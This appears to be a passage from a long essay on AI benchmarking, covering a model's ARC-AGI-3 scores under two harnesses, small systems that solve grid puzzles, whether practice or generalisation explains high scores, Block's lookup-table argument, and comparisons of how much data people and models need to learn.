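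OpenAI had promoted these two features before Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, says the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve longstanding problems in mathematics and finish a Pokémon game but did so badly on simple puzzle games. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first. Its low official score was therefore partly due to the harness discarding information.

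For Astra, ARC Prize reports these results on the semi-private games, with costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
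| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra's score hardly depends on the amount of reasoning. Even with no reasoning effort, it scores 96.7%, far above its best result on the Standard harness. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the improvement probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the conversation. ARC Prize can't confirm this because it did not test the two features separately.

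Each harness supports a different claim. The Standard harness treats all developers' models alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra still falls some way short of that. Human testers, however, did not have to reduce everything they knew to a note after every move. Letting a model remember its own thoughts therefore seems fair when comparing it with a person, especially as neither feature was designed for particular games. ARC Prize, which now reports both scores, predicted in the spring that the best general ideas from harnesses would become part of the models that companies sell.

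### Astra compared with people

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. In its new post, it accepts that Astra has passed human parity by this measure.

The comparison has two weaknesses with opposite effects. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so on hard levels Astra was compared with the more successful players. But ARC Prize paid its testers for attending and gave them $5 for each game they finished, with nothing extra for using fewer moves. Without a reason to save moves, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. People paid to save moves might have needed fewer. Astra's advantage is large enough that this may not reverse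 the result, but nobody has tested this.

Astra also cost much more than human players. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and every Astra run cost more than that. TBPN Digest describes a similar limit as a safeguard against buying a high score with computation. However, Astra made so few moves that its cost does not appear to come from blind search.

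In its notes, Astra recorded each game's objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. In a separate trial with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, Astra wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, added combat and moving patrols as it discovered them, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The spring models had lacked this ability to turn local observations into a working account of the whole game.

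### Small systems that solve the grid puzzles

While the leading models were being tested on games, several people showed that the older puzzles need little computation. Cognizant, an IT company, trained a model with 75 million parameters on ARC data alone. One of the model's two answers was right for about 76% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. Training it and producing all the answers took a little over four hours on one GPU. Its training data included the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles but not the answers.

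mvakde's model scored 44% after an hour and a half of training that cost 67 cents. A still smaller system, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts from random weights on each puzzle and looks for the shortest description of the examples, much as Legg and Hutter would recommend. It solves about 20% of the evaluation set.

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, searches for programs that compress the examples well, without using a neural network. It uses pattern-matchers based on core knowledge to decide which programs to try. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set and cost $0.000035 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times less than NVARC, the 2025 competition winner. NVARC had scored 24% alone. When Case and Danger combined the two, they reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two programs must have solved partly different puzzles.

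These results show that ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require a model trained on the internet. They don't show that learning from scratch is enough, because the designers supplied a good deal of knowledge about grids. Cognizant's model receives the row and column of every cell, and it is trained on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles. When mvakde removed a similar set of coordinates from his model, its score dropped from 44% to 24%. When he trained the model on each puzzle separately, the score dropped to 20%. Chollet's formula would count both the built-in structure and the training against these systems.

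Scale still helped these models. mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* reports that an earlier version scored higher with more layers, more training time and more data. Cognizant's model fell to 17% on ARC-AGI-2, or 22% when eight copies worked together. What it had learned from the first set of puzzles was of limited use on puzzles that combined several rules.

The small systems are a problem for the test because a model that can only fill in coloured grids matches language models that can also write software and translate Japanese. Its score of 76% is no more evidence of ability at other tasks than Deep Blue's chess was. The score is also on public puzzles, so designers can adjust a system to the set even if it never trains on the answers. mvakde would like ARC Prize to use the old puzzles to measure sample efficiency instead, with synthetic training data banned. He argues that enough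 training before the test can make any puzzle familiar, and that the leaderboard's cost per puzzle leaves out the cost of that training.

### Generalisation or practice

Astra's near-perfect score could mean that it can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar world by experimenting in it, or that OpenAI trained it on so many similar games that the private ones were familiar.

The second explanation is plausible because developers had had access to ARC Prize's first preview games since July 2025 and could have used a model to generate endless imitations for practice. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting. It said it would try to discount the effects on its official leaderboard, but without access to a model's training data it can do so only when a developer discloses the overfitting or the model's behaviour reveals it, as Gemini's did. OpenAI has not published Astra's training data.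 The rapid rise from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months is as consistent with deliberate practice as with a general improvement.

But practice on imitations would explain less here than it did for the grid puzzles, because the private games' mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones. To win, a model has to find out what the keys do in each game, which it can't do just by recognising the format. Astra found this out in fewer moves than people did. Training a model on thousands of invented games would teach it to explore, record rules and plan. If those skills work in 55 games the developer has never seen, the model has generalised, although the category of task was not new to its developers.

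There is therefore strong evidence of generalisation across game mechanics, but much weaker evidence of anything beyond small, turn-based games. A harder test of the two explanations would keep the demands but change the format, for example by putting equally simple hidden rules into an unfamiliar spreadsheet, a piece of laboratory equipment or a conversation with several people, and checking that untrained humans can work them out. If Astra did as well on such a test, practice on grid games could not be the main reason for its performance. How much such practice should count against a system is a separate question about what intelligence means.

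ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games are small, their rules never change at random, and each has a definite goal, unlike most situations people deal with. The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, and says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The launch publicity was less cautious. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in its opening sentence that the foundation had said the test would do this.

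### Chollet's predictions and the next test

Chollet has changed his mind more than once about what AI can do, usually because of results on his own tests. He long used ARC to argue that scale alone would not lead to general intelligence. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that performance on the test had barely changed even as models grew to the size of GPT-4.5. The o3 result persuaded him that reasoning models were different in kind. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, according to Semafor, he said to Fast Company that if scores on it rose quickly, AI would have moved genuinely closer to AGI. Scores improved rapidly within six months of the test's release.

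ARC Prize's expectations about particular abilities have held up less well. In December 2025 it expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it did, because the company does not discuss Astra's design. ARC Prize also wrote that month that machines that could adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations were "still well within the realm of science fiction". By July 2026 OpenAI was crediting GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, though solving a known problem need not change how mathematicians work.

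The next test, ARC-AGI-4, will probably measure innovation. Case and Danger describe it as a test of "open-ended innovation", though ARC Prize had released no official material on it when they wrote. In its post on Astra, the foundation says it is considering how to evaluate both open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities. Innovation will be difficult to score. ARC Prize could score ARC-AGI-3 by counting moves because each level had a known goal that somebody had already reached. An invention has no such baseline, and few untrained people could invent something in a 90-minute session.

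In December 2024 Chollet said that people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't depend on any single version of ARC. Astra can now do one large class of such tasks. If ARC-AGI-4 requires innovations that most people could not produce either, an AI's failure on it would not count as a remaining gap by his criterion.

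## Whether it matters how a skill was acquired

OpenAI has not said how much Astra practised on similar games before earning its score on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody can apply Chollet's definition of intelligence to that score without this information, though a definition based on performance doesn't require it.

The best-known argument that the origin of a skill matters comes from the philosopher Ned Block. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, his 1981 paper, argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person might type.

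### Block's machine

Block imagines programmers who write out every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches these conversations for one that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine searches for one that matches everything so far. The machine would pass Turing's imitation game, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

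Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant but are no evidence of how well he plays. Block does not think an intelligent machine has to work like a brain, or that a machine can only display its designers' intelligence. If the designers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own. He rules out one kind of process, but admits he can't say exactly what a better one needs.

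The machine would even appear to learn. Its stored conversations include those in which the judge explains an invented game and then plays it, so the machine would seem to pick up the rules as quickly as its programmers had chosen. It would therefore get full marks on a test of learning speed.

### Why nobody can build it

The number of possible inputs grows too fast for such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of sequences 20 tokens long is

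50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and 20 tokens make roughly one sentence.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, so Block considers a smaller count. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A table with one reply to each would fill about 100,000 terabytes, which a large data centre could hold. But a sensible reply depends on the conversation so far, so the table would need an entry for each possible conversation. There are 10³⁰ possible combinations of two sentences, 10⁴⁵ of three, and 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of 100, which is about an hour's conversation.

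Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. That is a fair answer to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. But a table of conversations would be too large to build, so any real system that can talk sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses must work out most of its replies from something far smaller.

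They don't show how much it works out and how much it stores. Block suggests a hybrid with a few stored conversations and tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist. When told "My father is afraid of everybody", that program picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. People get bored and misread questions, so a hybrid would not have to be perfect to pass for a person. A modern model could combine stored answers to common questions with narrow rules for variations on them. It would do well on any test made up of common questions, and the impossibility of the full table would not count against this explanation of its results.

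Some philosophers question whether even the full table would be unintelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that programmers need not think up the replies, because a computer could run an intelligent program on every possible input and store the results. McDermott argues that if the program had a mind, the table might be a faster, shorter-lived version of that program. Chollet would regard the table as a product of intelligence however it was filled, and the table would still be unable to learn anything missing from its entries.

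McDermott also describes David Dowe and Alan Hájek's proposal that a test-taker must be of reasonable size, which would force it to compress what it knows. This excludes the table, but it sets a condition on what is inside the machine. Block says that a similar amendment concedes his point. *Behaviorism and psychologism* tries to avoid the concession by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

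### How much data people and models use

No real system is a pure lookup table, so the practical question is how much data a system needed to acquire its skills. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports LeCun's estimate that a typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 15 trillion words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard 73 million by the age of ten. The daily figure is a rough assumption, but even if it were doubled, the model would have taken in about 100,000 times as many words as the child.

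In 2023 LeCun said that a person would need 20,000 years to read a model's training text, according to OODA Loop's *Meta’s AI chief doesn’t think AI super intelligence is coming anytime soon* (2023). A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 340,000 years to read 15 trillion words.

In another of LeCun's comparisons, the child receives more data than the model. The 20 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, they have sent roughly 100 terabytes. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he says those four years of vision contain as much data as all the public text on the internet, or half an hour of uploads to YouTube. He concludes that no system can reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

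Raw bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns from. One second of vision is much like the next, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason. Chollet's formula would count only the information in each stream that is relevant to a task and new to the learner. Nobody has measured that for the child or the model.

NDTV reports that LeCun, replying to Musk in November 2026, compared a learner driver's 20 hours of practice with the "billions of hours of training data" that car makers have. Despite that data, car makers still have no car that drives itself in all conditions (level 5).

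The reader who replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training made a fair point. At 16 waking hours a day, 17 years come to about 99,000 hours, during which the learner has ridden in cars, crossed roads and watched how other people move. LeCun's own estimate of 2 megabytes of visual data a second supports the reply, since it gives about 700 terabytes over those hours. But even if all 99,000 hours count, a billion hours is still about 10,000 times as many.

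| What is counted | Person | Machine | Machine's amount relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 73 million by age ten | 15 trillion | 200,000 times |
| Bytes | 100 terabytes of vision by age four | 60 terabytes of text | 0.6 times |
| Driving practice | 20 hours | 1 billion hours | 50 million times |
| All waking hours before the driving test | 99,000 hours | 1 billion hours | 10,000 times |

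LeCun gives no source for his billions of hours, and a company may record far more driving than it trains on. Level 5 is also a higher standard than people reach after 20 hours of practice, because few new drivers can cope with every road in all weather. Another reader told him that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people. Machines therefore seem to need more practice than people, but how much more is uncertain.

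### What Bach and Sutskever expect of a learner

Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and trained on far less text than people have read, yet would learn and reason much better. No human could meet this standard, since it requires outperforming humans with less material. A system can also be compact and trained on little text without meeting it. Cognizant's model for the ARC puzzles has 75 million parameters and was trained on no text, but it can only fill in grids.

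Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start another AI company, is more concerned with how well models generalise from their data. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model sees in pretraining and knows much less, but in his view knows it more deeply and would not make a model's mistakes. He also described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduced a second bug, and when he pointed that out, it brought back the first.

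Sutskever compares two students to explain why models have such failures despite their high test scores. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says models resemble the first student because developers collect every past competition problem, generate more and train on them all. He suspects that developers also choose much of their reinforcement learning with public tests in mind, often without meaning to.

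The comparison is persuasive about people, where quick learning is a sign of talent that also helps elsewhere. Sutskever needs to show that it applies to models too, and he offers examples rather than measurements. He was also speaking ten months before Astra's release. Astra's results in unfamiliar games don't refute his claim, because the games cover so little, but they would be surprising if it were true.

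### Pretraining as evolution

A defender of today's models can reply that the comparison with a child leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain is the result of billions of years of evolution, while a neural network starts with random weights. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution, and only what the model learns afterwards corresponds to childhood. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly regards language models as blank slates in ways that people are not, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

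One way to check the comparison is to ask how much each process can pass on. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits, so the whole genome can carry at most

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, but one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. That is about 2,700 times the size of the human genome, which has to specify the whole body as well as the brain.

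Not all of a genome's 750 megabytes need be useful content, but that is enough space to hold Cognizant's model five times over. A genome could therefore carry strong assumptions about objects, space and how to learn, but nowhere near as much information as a library.

Evolution and pretraining also provide different kinds of information. Chollet calls evolution an extremely low-bandwidth way of transferring information from the world to an organism. It can record only what affects survival and stays the same over very long periods, which is why he thinks people share most of their core knowledge with other primates. Nobody could have inherited knowledge of tax law or the programming language Python through evolution, but models learn both in pretraining. For tasks that depend on such knowledge, pretraining is much more like school than like evolution.

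Evolution may also have given humans a built-in value function, which pretraining may not supply. A value function is a running estimate of how well things are going, and it lets a learner correct itself before the final result. Sutskever suggests that emotions play this role in people. He told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thinks pretraining might produce something similar to emotions but isn't sure that it does.

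The comparison with evolution is partly right. A blank network needs some of its data just to acquire what a baby starts with, and it is unfair to count that part as slow learning. The comparison does not apply to the rest of the data, which teaches the model what people also have to learn during their lives. Nobody knows how the 20 trillion tokens divide between the two.

### One model scored twice

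The reply about evolution amounts to counting pretraining as priors instead of experience in Chollet's formula. Leaving aside the task's value and the required level of skill, each task's contribution to a model's score is its generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience.

Suppose the solution to a new task is 1,000 bits long. A model already holds 900 of those bits after pretraining, and it learns the other 100 from the task's examples on first exposure.

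If the examiner starts measuring after pretraining, the model's priors are 0.9 and its experience is 0.1. The difficulty can be at most 0.1, since the model already has the rest of the solution, and the example assumes it is exactly 0.1.

If the examiner starts with the untrained network instead, its priors are about zero and pretraining becomes part of its experience. Chollet defines experience separately for each task but says the definitions extend to a learner that keeps learning across many tasks. The difficulty stays at 0.1 as long as the shortest program that handles the pretraining material also contains the 900 bits. The experience depends on how quickly the network learned those bits. If it learned them at the first showing, they count as 0.9. If it retained nothing until the 50th showing, they were new each time and count as 50 × 0.9 = 45.

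| How pretraining counts | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As priors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.1 |
| As experience, absorbed at the first showing | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.1 |
| As experience, absorbed at the 50th showing | 0.1 | 0 | 45.1 | 0.1 / 45.1 ≈ 0.002 |

Counting pretraining as priors rather than experience makes no difference to a perfect learner's score. It changes the slow learner's score by a factor of 45, because priors can never exceed 1 and experience has no limit. If pretraining counts as priors, the score therefore doesn't show how slowly a model learned. Real networks are probably closer to the slow learner, since Udandarao and colleagues found that image models needed ten times as many examples for each equal gain in performance.

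A system that starts with the whole solution stored still scores 0, because the difficulty is 0 whether the examiner counts the stored solution as priors or as experience. Block's machine would therefore also score 0, even though it would converse perfectly.

A person's learning can also be measured from different starting points. A 17-year-old measured from the first driving lesson has large priors and 20 hours of experience, while the same person measured from birth has few priors and 17 years of experience. A fair comparison has to start both learners at similar points. LeCun counts a person's experience from the first lesson but a machine's from its random initial weights. A better match for the 20 hours would be the time a trained driving system needs to adapt to an unfamiliar city or vehicle.

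### Counting only the actions in a test

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions from the first move of a game, and by this count Astra is more efficient than people. Two systems that each finish a level in 50 moves get the same score, even if one has practised on ten million similar games and the other on none. The count also leaves out what a person learned in childhood, so it does not favour machines in every respect.

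An examiner can count actions without knowing anything about the training data. But the count can't distinguish a system that learns quickly from one that was well prepared. Block's machine, with a table of moves instead of sentences, could do as well as its programmers wanted.

It also leaves out energy. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses to attempt one game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, or 500,000 times as much. The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's prices also cover chips and staff. Still, the gap gives some support to Bach's complaint to Musser that current systems use vast amounts of computing power for even the simplest query.

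### What users need to know

Many people who build or use AI see no reason to care how a system acquired its skills. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and a pedestrian wants the car to stop. Neither is better off because the system learned from few examples. A model that can break into a bank's computers is also dangerous however much data it needed. Amodei accepts that the way people learn is an interesting puzzle but thinks it probably doesn't matter, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

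Copying strengthens this argument. Every human driver has to learn from the beginning, but a company can train one system and install it in all its cars. If a billion hours of driving produced a system that ran 50 million cars, that would be 20 hours of training per car, the same amount LeCun's teenager needs.

The main reply is that users also depend on how a system handles unexpected situations, where Chollet thinks skill is no longer enough. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), LeCun draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget to make a similar point, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". If efficient learners cope better with such situations, a system's learning efficiency is useful for buyers and regulators to know, however they define intelligence.

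This reply often conflates two kinds of efficiency. One is how much data it took to train the system, which is what LeCun, Bach and Sutskever mostly complain about. The other is how quickly the finished system learns something new, which is what matters when the unexpected happens. The two usually go together in people, but a model can need a lot of training data and still learn new things quickly afterwards. The regression models of Raventós and colleagues, for example, became good learners only after training on thousands of different tasks. Sutskever's first student practised the same kind of problem for 10,000 hours, which is a reason to worry more about narrow practice than about large amounts of data.

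### Evidence that would decide between them

A laboratory could test whether efficient training predicts success on unfamiliar tasks. It would train pairs of models to the same scores on familiar work, one with the current method and a great deal of data, and the other with a more efficient method and perhaps a tenth as much data. People outside the laboratory would then invent tasks of a new kind and give both models 5, 50 and 500 examples of each. If the models that had needed less data regularly learned the new tasks faster, inefficient training would be a useful warning sign even for people who care only about results. If there were no difference, the extra data would matter mainly because of its cost.

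Outside researchers could run a simpler study on systems already in use. Before an employer gives several models a new kind of work, the researchers would record each model's benchmark scores and how quickly it learns a few unfamiliar tasks. After some months, they would check which measure better predicted the models' failures at that work. If benchmark scores predicted them just as well, there would be little practical reason to measure learning separately.

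Neither study would settle the disagreement about Block's machine, which is designed never to fail at anything a judge could try within the hour. Someone who thinks the machine unintelligent is making a claim about what "intelligent" means, which no test result could refute. For systems that can exist, there are always tasks that nobody has stored or practised, and researchers can test how well each system learns them.
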